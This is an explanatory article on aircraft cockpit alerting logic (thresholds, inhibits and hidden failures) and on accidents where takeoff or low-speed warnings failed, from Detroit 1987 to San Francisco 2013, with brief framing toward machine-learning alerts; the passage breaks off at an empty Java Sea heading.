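# Cockpit alerts that fell silent, flooded the crew or went unheard, and what they imply for machine-learning systems

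## How does an aircraft decide when to warn its crew?

A flight-deck alert is any sound, light, vibration or message meant to draw the crew's attention to a condition. The aircraft uses a set of rules, called alerting logic, to determine from sensor readings whether to issue an alert. On early airliners, a rule could consist of one switch and one lamp. On current aircraft, computers compare readings from many systems, discard those that look faulty, hold back some alerts and rank the rest by urgency.

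In several accidents, the alerting logic gave no warning, stopped warning at the wrong moment, or produced more alerts than two pilots could sort through. In others, the alert sounded but the pilots did not hear it or did not believe it. Engineers who want to put a learned system on the flight deck, meaning one trained on data instead of programmed with hand-written rules, face the same problems when that system has to warn the crew that its output may be wrong.

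### One alert from sensor to crew

NASA's *A320 Alerting Issues*, a set of tables on Airbus A320 alerts, covers the fairly simple case of an engine fire that starts just after V1 during takeoff. Beyond V1, the crew continue the takeoff because too little runway may remain to stop.

The engine has two loops that sense heat. At any moment, each loop reads normal, reads hot (its temperature has passed a set threshold) or has failed. The fire warning comes on if both loops read hot, if one reads hot while the other has failed, or if both fail within five seconds. This rule contains several links of the chain. The failure signal is a validity check, which tests whether the logic may use a reading. The temperature limit is the threshold, and the five seconds are a time condition. The warning stays off if one loop reads hot while the other reads normal, so one loop that reads hot by mistake cannot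 raise it as long as the other works.

The logic treats the last of those conditions as a fire even without a valid temperature reading, presumably because two separate loops rarely break within seconds of each other unless flame has burned through both.

The next step is the inhibit, a rule that holds back an alert in certain conditions, often in certain phases of flight. NASA lists none for the fire warning, but one holds back messages about faults in the loops until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 feet. Inhibits can also apply to serious alerts. Aviation Hunt's *21 Air Conditioning*, a secondary copy of an A320 alert table, lists the loss of the main generators as a top-level warning with a continuous chime, but shows that it is inhibited in two phases of flight.

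If no inhibit blocks an alert, the system ranks it against any other active alerts. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), normally puts time-critical warnings first, such as those for terrain and windshear, followed by other warnings, then cautions, then advisories. If the burning aircraft were also about to hit a hill, the spoken "pull up" would therefore play before the fire chime. The FAA recommends playing one sound at a time and letting it finish, unless the crew need that time to deal with something more urgent. An interrupted sound may play again afterwards if its condition persists.

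The pilots get a warning only at that point. On the A320, a chime repeats continuously and red master warning lights flash on the glareshield, the ledge below the windscreen. A red message with the engine's number appears on ECAM, the central Airbus display for system alerts. Red lights also come on at the overhead fire button and on the pedestal between the pilots, and a second screen switches to the engine page. Pressing the master light stops the flashing and the chime, but the red message remains until the loops cool below the threshold, with at least one still working.

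Once the alert goes off, NASA expects the crew to control the aircraft first, then fly the climb profile for an engine failure or fire, carry out the ECAM fire procedure, and land on one engine. NASA's table lists no sight, sound or sensation by which the pilots could notice the fire themselves, so they have to act on the alert alone. A leak of hot bleed air, the compressed air that an engine supplies to other systems, can set off the same lights and chime. The pilots then have no obvious sign that there is no fire, and even an engine that runs normally does not rule one out.

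### Three urgency levels and one rule

In the US, section 25.1322 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs these alerts on transport aircraft. FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) sorts them by how soon the crew must know and how soon they must act. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An advisory requires awareness, though not necessarily immediately, and may require a response later.

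Most of the visible differences between alerts follow from that ranking. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and advisories may be any colour except red or green. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing, though vibration can replace one of them. An advisory can be a line of text where pilots look from time to time. The rule also requires an alert to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and decide what to do, and to disappear once the condition has gone.

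On the A320, a plain engine failure is a caution, with amber text and a single chime, while an engine fire is a warning. The failure alert triggers only when the core speed is below idle, the engine's master switch is on and the fire button has not been pushed. Without the last two conditions, the alert would presumably also go off after a crew shut down an engine on purpose.

The clause most relevant to what went wrong in later accidents requires alerts to be readily detectable and intelligible "under all foreseeable operating conditions, including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". Under the FAA's guidance, pilots must be able to pick out the newest or most urgent alert within a category, for instance because it appears at the top of its group. If the messages don't all fit on the screen, a marker should show how many are out of view and how urgent they are. The guidance also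 advises manufacturers to evaluate alerts in combination as well as singly, with pilots of varied backgrounds.

Even so, neither the rule nor the guidance specifies how many simultaneous alerts a crew must be able to understand, or how quickly. A manufacturer may also propose a different way to comply from the one in the guidance. Whether a crew can understand several alerts at once therefore depends largely on which combinations the manufacturer foresees and tests.

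The European text, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes on the same page as *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, matches the American one almost word for word. Regulators aligned the two deliberately. According to the FAA, American, European and Canadian authorities began revising the rule with industry in 2002, and the new versions came out in 2010 and 2011. The authorities have since disagreed over failure flags, the marks on the main flight display that show when a displayed value or its source has failed.

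How an alert is classified has legal consequences. In one certification project, EASA found that the applicant had classified a mismatch between flight data sources during takeoff, including airspeed sources, as a warning but had designed the alert as a caution. EASA listed this as a breach of the rule, which requires warnings to be red.

### Lists of messages and separate lights

The 1977 version of the US rule prescribed separate coloured lights. When the FAA replaced it in 2010, it judged that integrated sounds, displays, vibrations and messages alert crews better and help them more with decisions. The best-known integrated systems are ECAM and EICAS, its counterpart on many Boeing aircraft.

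ECAM's upper screen shows engine data and warnings, and its lower screen shows the page that suits the current phase of flight, according to *Flight Phase Mode (ECAM)*, a short explanation from the airline engineering school KLM UK Training. In *Warnings, hierarchy and ECAM*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, one contributor describes three levels of alert. The highest triggers red master lights and a repeating chime, the middle level triggers amber master lights and a single chime, and the lowest triggers only an amber light on the affected system's button. KLM UK Training's example of the lowest level is the loss of one of a fuel tank's two pumps, which the crew need only monitor. Airbus's numbering thus puts the lower two levels in the regulator's category of cautions. Advisories rank below all three levels and make no sound.

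Pilots can learn little from a chime about what has failed. The table for the loss of a hydraulic system in NASA's *A320 Alerting Issues* lists a single chime, which is also the sound for an engine failure. The sound conveys urgency, and the pilots have to read the ECAM screen for the message and the actions to take. Alerts are also ranked. During a 2017 engine malfunction on an Airbus, investigated by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), an advisory appeared first. Six seconds later, the screen showed a message about the control system of engine 4 with its checklist, accompanied by a single chime and the master caution light. The crew dealt with the later message first because it ranked higher.

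EICAS also groups its messages by urgency, with warnings at the top, then cautions, then advisories, and puts the newest message first in each group. Unlike ECAM, it does not list the actions to take beside each message, so the crew use a separate checklist, on paper or on another screen.

The Boeing 737, which dates from the 1960s, still has no central list of this kind. Individual lights sit on the panels of the systems they belong to, and a master caution light with a small group of labels beside it directs the pilots to the right panel. Urgent conditions have distinct sounds, such as a bell for fire and a clacker for excessive speed, and a stick shaker vibrates the control column when a stall is near. This works well enough for one simple fault, but when several lights and sounds come on at once, the pilots must work out whether they belong together. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety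 Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators on the two 737 MAX crashes, concludes that the crews had no tools for finding the most effective response among the alerts they received.

### What one threshold can and cannot do

Any alerting rule has four possible outcomes. When the condition exists, the alert either comes on, which is a hit, or stays off, which is a miss. When the condition doesn't exist, an alert is a false alert and silence is correct. A nuisance alert is technically right but useless to the crew at that moment, like a message about an engine they have just shut down themselves.

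The FAA, by contrast, calls an alert "false" only if a failure of the alerting system or its sensor caused it. If the system worked as designed but the alert was inappropriate, the FAA calls it a nuisance. A fire loop that correctly senses hot air from a leaking duct would then produce a nuisance alert, although NASA's table calls the result a false fire warning. For comparing alerting rules, it is simpler and better to count any alert as false if the condition it warns of is absent, whatever caused the alert.

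The alert threshold determines how a detector's errors divide between misses and false alerts. Suppose a fire detector with one heat sensor is used on 100,100 flights, 100 of which have a fire. The highest temperature at the sensor on each flight follows a bell curve, with an average of 200 °C and a standard deviation of 40 °C on flights without a fire, and an average of 400 °C and a standard deviation of 60 °C on flights with one. The two curves overlap, so some fires produce lower sensor temperatures than the hottest healthy engines.

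| Alert above | Hits | Misses | False alerts | Correct silence | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 280 °C | 98 | 2 | 2,275 | 97,725 | 4% |
| 320 °C | 91 | 9 | 135 | 99,865 | 40% |
| 360 °C | 75 | 25 | 3 | 99,997 | 96% |

Raising the limit from 280 °C to 360 °C removes nearly all the false alerts but lets 23 more fires go unreported. No setting in between avoids both errors. Pilots learn the figures in the last column from experience. At the lowest limit, the detector catches almost every fire, but about 24 in 25 of its alerts are wrong because fires are so rare. The FAA warns that frequent false and nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and reduce their confidence in the system, so that they may ignore a real alert. A low threshold can therefore lead the crew to miss fires that the detector caught.

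To reduce both errors at once, the designer needs better information. A second sensor provides some, but how much depends on how the logic combines the two readings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of two loops reads hot by mistake on one flight in 1,000 and detects 95 fires in 100. If their errors are independent and the logic requires both to read hot, false alerts fall to one flight in a million, but only about 90 fires in 100 raise the alert (0.95 × 0.95). The A320's rule recovers part of that loss because a loop known to have failed can no longer block the other. However, hot air from a leak may reach both loops, in which case their errors are not independent and most of the reduction in false alerts disappears. Delaying the alert involves a similar trade-off, since it filters out brief spikes in the reading but gives the crew a few seconds less to respond to a real fire.

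### The price of holding an alert back

Designers add validity checks because a broken sensor can produce any value, including one that looks like an emergency. But these checks can also reject accurate readings in a real emergency, when the values may be extreme enough to look like a fault. On Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, such a check silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was stalled. Designers have to decide how the warning logic should treat a rejected reading, and the A320's fire loops show that it doesn't have to stay silent.

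That solution has a gap too. NASA notes that when flame burns through both loops, the alerts can stop as though the fire were out. They return only when the logic detects the double failure, about five seconds later. The messages that would explain the change are among those held back until 1,500 feet, so a crew that has just taken off could see the fire warning disappear and return without any message about the loops.

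Inhibits suppress alerts that would do more harm than good. The FAA recommends them where an alert could create a hazard by distracting the pilots or prompting them to respond, where it would give them unnecessary information, and where one message can replace several that follow from the same failure. For example, after the crew shuts down a burning A320 engine, the overhead panel shows faults in that engine's generator, hydraulic and air-conditioning systems, but the alerting logic keeps the corresponding messages off ECAM.

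A pilot who cancels an alert knows that it occurred, whereas an inhibited alert never appears. If the inhibit depends on the phase of flight, the logic must also determine that phase from other sensors, and an error there can suppress an alert that the crew needed. When the crew inhibits alerts manually, the FAA recommends a clear and unmistakable indication for as long as the inhibit lasts. Its guidance on inhibits does not recommend such an indication for automatic ones. Instead, the manufacturer should document analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety. In flight, the pilots may be unable to tell whether an alert is absent because nothing is wrong or because the logic has inhibited it.

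## Why did takeoff warnings fail to sound when the flaps were not set?

Flaps and slats are panels that extend from the back and front edges of the wing so that it can carry the aircraft at low speed. CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008* (2011) is the Spanish accident investigators' final report on the McDonnell Douglas MD-82 that crashed in Madrid in 2008. It gives the aircraft's stall speed as 123 knots at the planned takeoff setting and 160 knots with the flaps and slats retracted. The pilots raised the nose at 157 knots. Until then the aircraft had accelerated normally, so the acceleration gave no sign of the mistake. Airliners therefore carry a takeoff configuration warning to catch it while there is still runway left.

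### What the warning checks, and what arms it

On the MD-80 series, which includes the MD-82, the warning sounds when the aircraft is on the ground, both thrust levers are forward and at least one item is set wrongly for takeoff. These items include the slats, flaps, parking brake, tailplane angle and spoilers (panels that reduce lift). The crew hear alternating tones and a synthetic voice that names the item. The system compares the flap lever's position with a takeoff setting that the pilots enter on a small wheel, so if they enter the wrong setting and then move the lever to match it, the flap warning does not sound.

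The ground and thrust conditions prevent nuisance alerts. Without the ground condition, the horn would sound whenever the crew retracted the flaps after takeoff, and without the thrust condition it would sound at the gate. But each condition depends on its own switches and wiring, and if either signal is missing, the warning stays silent even when the flaps are not set.

A takeoff warning is silent on every correct takeoff, so a crew can't tell a failed warning from a working one until someone tests the system or forgets to set the flaps. Engineers call this a hidden failure. After a crash in Detroit in 1987, an FAA working group reviewed the takeoff warnings on large jets. According to CIAIAC, the group found that on most aircraft of the time, the crew would not notice that the warning had failed.

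### Detroit, 1987: no power to the warning

Northwest 255, also an MD-82, took off from Detroit on 16 August 1987 with its flaps and slats retracted, struck a light pole and crashed. The crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground, according to the FAA's account of the accident, *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*. One passenger, a four-year-old, survived. The NTSB found that neither pilot had read out the taxi checklist, which included the flap check, and that the takeoff warning had no electrical power.

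The warning was part of a central unit that produced the cockpit's horns and voices. In a letter with its safety recommendations, NTSB (1988) traced the loss of power by elimination to the P-40 circuit breaker, which connected the unit's second power supply to an electrical bus. If that power supply had failed internally, a fail light on the unit would have come on and a relay inside would have locked until mechanics released it. Investigators found the relay unlocked, so the supply must have lost its 28-volt input from the bus. The crew would have noticed if the whole bus had failed, so that left the breaker.

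The investigators found no malfunction in the breaker and could not establish why it had passed no current. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), citing the *Detroit News*, reported that the manufacturer had warned airlines in four letters between 1981 and 1983 that breakers of this type were unreliable. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the manufacturer later petitioned the NTSB to reopen the case, arguing that the crew might have disconnected the warning themselves, as they had allegedly done on another MD-80 two days earlier. The company had an interest in that explanation, and even if the crew did pull a breaker on the earlier aircraft, that is weak evidence that they did so on this one.

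Whatever the cause, no light alerted the pilots to the failure. In *Families want answers at hearing*, Lear and Hundley reported a company official's testimony at the public hearing that a failed breaker would give the crew no signal. He also said that the company had issued an incorrect analysis in which a warning light came on. Anyone who relied on that analysis would have thought that pilots could see the failure.

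The crew also did not have to test the warning before that takeoff. AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents* notes that Northwest required a test only when a crew first received an aircraft. This crew had taken over the aircraft in Minneapolis that morning and had since flown it to Saginaw by way of Detroit, according to Flight Safety Foundation (1989). A loss of power to the warning after Minneapolis would therefore have gone unnoticed.

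*Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (NTSB, 1988) recommended that the FAA investigate how reliable circuit breakers were and how faults inside them could disable other systems. It also called for modifying the MD-80 series so that the existing fail light on the overhead panel would reveal such a loss of power, and for guidance on how critical each warning is and how far the warning system should monitor itself.

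### Dallas, 1988: a fault in the arming switch circuit

A year later, on 31 August 1988, Delta 1141 attempted to take off from Dallas–Fort Worth without its flaps and slats set. Fourteen of the 108 people on board died. The aircraft was a Boeing 727, an older design from another manufacturer, but its takeoff warning also failed to sound. This time the fault was in the circuit of the switch that armed the horn when the thrust levers moved forward. With that circuit open, the horn would have stayed unarmed during the takeoff run, as if the engines were still idling. The NTSB named the warning's failure as one of two probable causes, alongside poor cockpit discipline. At Detroit it had listed the warning's failure only as a contributing factor.

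### Lanzarote, 2007: a breaker left open

The other arming condition is that the aircraft is on the ground, which the MD-80 detects with switches in the nose landing gear. When the aircraft's weight compresses the leg, the switches complete a circuit that energises two groups of relays, which pass the ground signal to other systems. Without current, the relays return to their flight position. This default keeps the air-data probe heaters running if the circuit fails in flight, but a failure on the ground disables the takeoff warning.

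On 5 June 2007, an MD-83 of the charter airline MAP took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted, and the takeoff warning did not sound. CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2009) traces the failure to a circuit breaker, K-33, which powers the left group of relays. Mechanics had opened it the night before to test the strobe lights and had not closed it. Boeing, which had taken over the aircraft's manufacturer, called for that test only every 450 hours, but the mechanics did it at routine checks every three days, and sometimes daily.

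The aircraft stalled as it left the ground and rolled 63 degrees one way and 60 degrees the other. The crew regained control once their speed passed 200 knots and returned with all 146 people unhurt.

K-33 feeds many relays, so this failure had other visible signs. While taxiing at Madrid before the previous flight, the crew had seen a failure light for the stall warning and several other abnormal indications. They tried to reset the affected systems, took off, and saw the same indications again at Lanzarote. They had also skipped the test of the takeoff warning. The day before, a different crew had returned to the stand with the same symptoms. The mechanics who reset the breaker then found no damaged wires, but wrote in the log that they had, to explain the delay. The next night, their colleagues left the breaker open again.

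CIAIAC made four recommendations, on the airline's procedures, its training and the Austrian authority's supervision. None dealt with the design of the warning or how often crews should test it. Lanzarote now looks like a precursor to the Madrid accident, but the report appeared in October 2009, fourteen months after that accident. Boeing had reacted sooner to a 2007 takeoff without flaps by adding another flap check to its manuals, but Spanair, the airline in the Madrid accident, already had that check.

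### Madrid, 2008: a hot probe and a suspected relay

When Spanair flight 5022 first taxied out on 20 August 2008, its flaps were correctly set, but the pilots noticed that the outside-air temperature probe read far too high and returned to the stand. The reading reached 104 °C because the probe's anti-ice heater, which should run only in flight, was running on the ground.

One relay in the left group, R2-5, controls both this heater and the ground signal for the takeoff warning. If the relay stays in its flight position on the ground, the heater runs and the warning is off. The hot probe may have been a sign that the warning was off, but nothing in the cockpit indicated the connection. The maintenance manual did not help either, because its troubleshooting steps covered only a heater that failed to heat in flight.

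The mechanics consulted the list of equipment that may be out of order at departure. It allowed a flight without the probe heater if no icing was forecast, so they pulled the heater's breaker. This corrected the temperature reading but did not fix any fault in the relay. In a test on a similar MD-88 after the accident, the NTSB disconnected relay R2-5 and the takeoff warning stopped working. The probe temperature rose, but no indication showed the state of the relay or the warning. When the testers also opened the heater's breaker, as the mechanics in Madrid had done, the temperature no longer rose, so there was no indication of a problem.

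On the second departure, the captain interrupted the checklist just before the flap item by asking the first officer to request taxi clearance. In the last check before takeoff, the first officer read out "eleven", the planned flap angle, although the flaps were at zero. No takeoff warning sounded. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground seconds after liftoff, killing 154 of the 172 people on board and seriously injuring the other 18.

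CIAIAC could not establish why the warning had failed, and its laboratory tests of the recovered relay did not show whether the relay was at fault. In the first series, the relay ran hot and one pair of contacts in the heater's section opened when it should have stayed closed. In the second, after technicians had removed pieces of wire stuck to it since the crash, the relay worked within its specifications. When they then held the heater's contacts together to imitate a jam, the warning's contacts still worked normally. The third series showed that the heater's contacts had melted together at some point and separated again, but not whether this happened before, during or after the accident. Welded heater contacts would explain the hot probe, but the second series suggests that they would not by themselves explain why the warning failed.

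The service history is stronger evidence of a relay fault. Boeing knew of 13 cases between 2000 and 2008 in which the warning failed its pre-flight test and replacing the R2-5 relay fixed it. In six other cases, a hot probe and a failed test occurred together, and replacing the relay fixed four of them. A power loss like the one at Detroit is an unlikely explanation for Madrid. The stall warning on the cockpit recording has the echo of two loudspeakers, which suggests that the captain's loudspeaker had power, and it shared its power supply with the takeoff warning.

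The investigation led to 33 recommendations, including that Spanair specify which pilot sets the flaps and which one verifies them. Two months after the accident, EASA had already ordered European operators of the DC-9, MD-80, MD-90 and Boeing 717 to test the takeoff warning before every flight. Within days of that order, the FAA's safety alert *Importance of Standard Operating Procedures* recommended, but did not require, that airlines make sure their procedures kept the warning working.

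### How much a shorter test interval helps

Suppose a warning fails at a constant rate λ per hour and mechanics or pilots test it every T hours. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λT. Since the failure can come at any moment in the interval, it stays hidden for half the interval on average. The share of time for which the warning is dead, its average unavailability, is therefore about

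λT / 2.

If the warning fails once in 100,000 hours on average, testing it every 100 hours leaves it inoperative for 0.00001 × 100 / 2 = 0.0005 of the time, or one hour in 2,000. Testing it every two hours, roughly once per short flight, reduces that to one hour in 100,000, so the same equipment is fifty times less likely to be inoperative when a crew needs it. Testing it daily on an aircraft that flies five hours a day leaves it inoperative for one hour in 40,000.

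If crews forgot to set the flaps on one takeoff in 100,000 (an invented figure), they would take off with neither flaps nor warning once in 200 million flights with the 100-hour test and once in 10 billion with the two-hour test.

These results assume that every test detects the fault, and that the fault is unrelated to the crew's mistake. The Madrid accident gives reason to doubt both assumptions. Spanair required the test only before the first flight of the day. The flight recorder showed six episodes of a hot probe over three days, none of them before a day's first flight. If the relay caused these episodes, it may have worked each morning when the crew tested the warning and failed later. If the same fault also silenced the warning on the day of the accident, then it both disabled the warning and sent the aircraft back to the stand, where the crew retracted the flaps and began again,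 late and under pressure. Multiplying the probability of the fault by the probability of the crew's mistake would then make the accident look much less likely than it was.

The formula also leaves out human error in maintenance. At Lanzarote a circuit breaker was open, but no component had broken. A test before each flight would have found the open breaker, provided the crew carried it out.

The FAA's working group had recommended such a test after Detroit, but conceded that a full test was practically impossible and that no test protects against a failure that happens after it. The manufacturer had also recommended the test in a 1987 telex. AOPA writes that the FAA then made the test compulsory before each takeoff, but the Spanish investigators describe only recommendations. They surveyed five other European airlines with aircraft of this family and found that two did not test before every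 flight.

### Was the warning only a backup?

The old test intervals followed from how regulators classified the warning. The FAA began requiring it on new designs in March 1978, too late to apply to the MD-80, although manufacturers fitted it anyway. Because the FAA considered the system a backup for the crew, it classed it as non-essential, meaning that its failure would not make the aircraft unsafe. On this view, pilots set the flaps and confirm them with a checklist, and the horn matters only if they have failed to do both. The NTSB's finding on Detroit followed similar reasoning. The Los Angeles Times' *Poor Pilot Procedure Ruled Cause of Crash Fatal to 156* reported that the board accepted the alarm might have averted the accident but counted its failure only as a contributing factor.

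Classifying the takeoff warning as a backup has some merit. A failed warning does no harm if the flaps are set, and a working one does not always prevent an accident. Alarms sounded on LAPA 3142 and Helios 522, and both aircraft crashed. But the classification assumes that the checklist rarely fails. CIAIAC cites audits of normal airline flights in which observers counted an average of 1.85 deviations from procedure per flight. Most deviations have no consequences, so crews seldom learn that they made them. Checklist items also tend to fail together. At Lanzarote the investigators counted at least six successive errors. In Madrid an interruption caused the crew to skip the flap item, and their expectation that the flaps were set undermined the later checks. When the crews advanced the thrust levers, the warning was the only protection left.

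The departure rules also conflicted with the classification because, with few exceptions, they did not allow an airliner to leave with a takeoff warning known to be broken. The FAA changed its guidance in 1993, and EASA's now matches it. Both treat the system as essential because a failed warning combined with wrongly set flaps can be catastrophic. That classification calls for greater reliability through duplicated circuits, better monitoring or more frequent checks. The MD-80s in service kept their older design.

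Pilots can rely on the takeoff warning without deciding to, because when they hear nothing they have no reason to look at the flaps again unless they know that the warning is broken. None of this proves that pilots skip the flap check because they count on the horn, and none of the investigations found a crew who reasoned that way. In July 2009 the crew of another Spanair aircraft, an MD-87, saw the probe temperature climb while taxiing and remembered the accident. They tested the takeoff warning and found that it did not work, then checked that the aircraft was correctly set for takeoff and flew to Barcelona. Mechanics there replaced the R2-5 relay, and the high readings stopped.

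## Why did crews get no timely warning as the autothrottle let speed decay?

An autothrottle is a computer that moves the thrust levers. On approach it usually holds the speed the pilots selected, adding thrust when the aircraft slows and reducing it when the aircraft speeds up. It is so reliable that pilots can come to rely on it without deciding to, as they do on the takeoff warning. At Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, the autothrottle stopped holding speed and the crews noticed too late. Over the Java Sea in 2021, it reduced thrust on only one of two engines.

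### Modes and the mode display

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010) explains that the autothrottle's function depends on its mode. During climb, the autothrottle sets a fixed thrust and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. On approach, the autopilot follows the path to the runway and the autothrottle controls speed. Just before touchdown, the aircraft has to slow, so the autothrottle changes to a landing mode and pulls the thrust levers back to idle.

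Pilots can read the current mode in a strip of text at the top of the primary flight display, the screen that also shows speed, attitude and altitude. The text on the left shows the autothrottle's mode. On the 737-800, MCP SPD means the autothrottle is holding the selected speed, and RETARD means it is in the landing mode. When the mode changes, the text changes, but no chime sounds and no warning light comes on.

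A chime at every mode change would nearly always be a nuisance alert. Modes change many times on a normal flight, usually because a pilot has pressed a button or the aircraft has reached the point where the next mode should begin. An alert that sounded only when RETARD was dangerous would need a reliable height measurement, because the mode is correct at 20 feet but dangerous at 2,000.

Pilots often miss written mode messages. The Dutch Safety Board cites research from the 1990s onwards which found that pilots do not actively look at them. Airbus tells crews flying its aircraft to call out each mode change. Turkish Airlines' manual also prescribed these callouts, but the airline's pilots did not all make them the same way.

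### Amsterdam, 2009: a false height that passed the check

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board, crashed about 1.5 km short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying under the supervision of the captain, who was also his instructor, and a safety pilot sat behind them.

The autothrottle gets the aircraft's height from a radio altimeter, which times a radio signal's trip to the ground and back. The 737-800 has two radio altimeters, and the autothrottle uses the left one unless that altimeter's computer marks the reading as unusable.

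On this flight the left altimeter read −8 feet. On the ground, the reading is normally between −2 and −6 feet. A height of −8 feet cannot occur in reality, but it is within the system's design range of −20 to 2,500 feet, and the computer labelled it "normal". The captain's display therefore showed no failure flag, and the autothrottle did not switch to the right altimeter, which was reading correctly. The label meant that the computer had found no fault in the altimeter, but the computer had not checked whether the height made sense for an aircraft 2,000 feet up.

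The investigators found no single cause for the false reading. The computer's manufacturer suggested that the signal had passed straight from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one without reaching the ground.

The landing mode engages only when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are beyond 12.5 degrees, a speed mode is active, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the glide path, the normal line of descent to the runway. When the crew selected a fixed rate of descent to reach it, they met the last of these conditions, and the autothrottle pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

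| Local time | Height | Speed | What happened |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| by 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | about 168 kt | RETARD replaces MCP SPD and the levers go to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 kt | The aircraft reaches the glide path from above |
| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | 158 kt | The crew select landing flaps |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 kt | Speed falls below the selected value |
| about 10:25:38 | 500–600 ft | 126 kt | The box around the speed turns amber and flashes |
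| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | 107 kt | The stick shaker starts |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 ft | – | The levers reach full thrust, with the aircraft already stalled |
| 10:26:02 | ground | – | The flight recorder stops |

For roughly the first 75 seconds, the crew expected idle thrust because they wanted the aircraft to descend and slow down. To detect the fault after that, they would have had to notice that the levers had not moved. Meanwhile the autopilot, which used the accurate right-hand altimeter, kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path. All three pilots were busy with the landing checklist or a message to the cabin crew. The stick shaker activated 24 seconds after the speed fell below the selected value, and every sign of low speed during those 24 seconds was visual.

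The faulty altimeter set off other alerts. The landing gear warning sounded several times during the descent, first above 8,000 feet, because a height reading near zero with the wheels up indicates a landing without them. Later an amber light indicated a problem with the speed brakes, and the guidance bars vanished from the captain's display. None of these alerts identified the altimeter or the autothrottle. The captain and the safety pilot mentioned the radio altimeter, so they seem to have suspected it. But the manuals gave them reason to think that an approach with the right autopilot used the right altimeter, and did not explain that the autothrottle still depended on the left one.

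Simulator tests showed that the stick shaker activated early enough for the crew to recover if they had applied full thrust at once. The first officer began to push the levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still in its landing mode, pulled the levers back. Nine seconds passed before the levers reached full thrust. According to Boeing's test data, recovery from a full stall takes 500 to 800 feet of height, and the aircraft had only 400 to 450 feet left when it stalled.

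Boeing knew of the hazard by 2004, when its safety review board discussed two cases in which negative readings had triggered the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because it believed pilots had enough warnings and indications to intervene. After the accident, the Dutch investigators asked whether crews should have a procedure for such a failure in flight. Boeing replied that a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and this one produced no alert or flag.

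The lack of an alert also kept the fault out of the statistics. Data from the accident aircraft showed 148 false height readings over 1,143 flights, but pilots had reported only a few of them. On two earlier flights the landing mode had come on too early, and neither crew had logged it. Boeing judged the risk partly from pilots' reports. It also calculated failure rates over all flight hours, although this failure can trigger the landing mode only during the approach, a small part of each flight.

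### San Francisco, 2013: an alert 11 seconds before impact

Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of its 291 passengers died. According to AIN's *Authorities Cite Approach Mismanagement Asiana Crash* (2014), an article in the aviation trade press, the aircraft was well above the glide path when the captain at the controls selected an unsuitable autopilot mode. The aircraft began to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle by hand. The autothrottle then changed to HOLD, a mode in which the levers stay where the pilot leaves them, and stopped controlling airspeed.

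The 777's autothrottle normally engages by itself if the speed falls too low, but not when it is in HOLD. The pilot, who was still learning to fly the 777, told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working" (Jacobsen, *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*). In remarks quoted by AOPA, Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB member and former airline pilot, said he thought the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it wasn't designed to do, and that the pilot's training might have misled him.

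Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013* reports that 34 seconds before impact, the aircraft was at 500 feet and flying at 134 knots, just below its target speed. By 200 feet it had slowed to 118 knots. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, the low-speed alert came about 11 seconds before impact, so the aircraft had by then been below its target speed for about 23 seconds. AIN puts the stick shaker at seven seconds before impact, and Aviation Safety Network puts it at four. Either way it came too late, because the aircraft could no longer go around when the crew tried to.

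No false reading was involved here. The weakness was that the alert took too little account of height. A pilot can regain speed by lowering the nose, at a cost in height of

h = (v₁² − v₂²) / 2g,

ignoring drag and any change in thrust. To get from 118 knots (60.7 metres per second) back to 134 knots (68.9 metres per second), the aircraft would have had to descend about 180 feet, and it was at 200 feet. Adding thrust was the only way out, and jet engines need several seconds to build up thrust from idle. At 5,000 feet the same loss of 16 knots would have been easy to correct. Height and speed together determine how much energy the aircraft has to spare, which is why engineers speak of a low-energy alert.

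The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA, asked for an expert panel to develop requirements for "context-dependent low energy alerting systems". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014), such a system would take into account altitude, airspeed and what the engines can deliver. The NTSB also wanted Boeing's training manual to demonstrate when the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection.

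According to KQED, Asiana argued that nothing had indicated that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining the set speed. The mode display did change to HOLD, but no alert drew attention to the change. AIN's *Asiana Critical Boeing 777s Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that the airline also wanted the low-speed alert to be audible. AIN's other account has an alert heard in the cockpit, so Asiana presumably meant a sound that identified low speed rather than a general caution tone. The airline had an interest in blaming the design, but its complaint that the alert left too little time agrees with the recorded times.

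### Java Sea, 2021: a monitor with a faulty input

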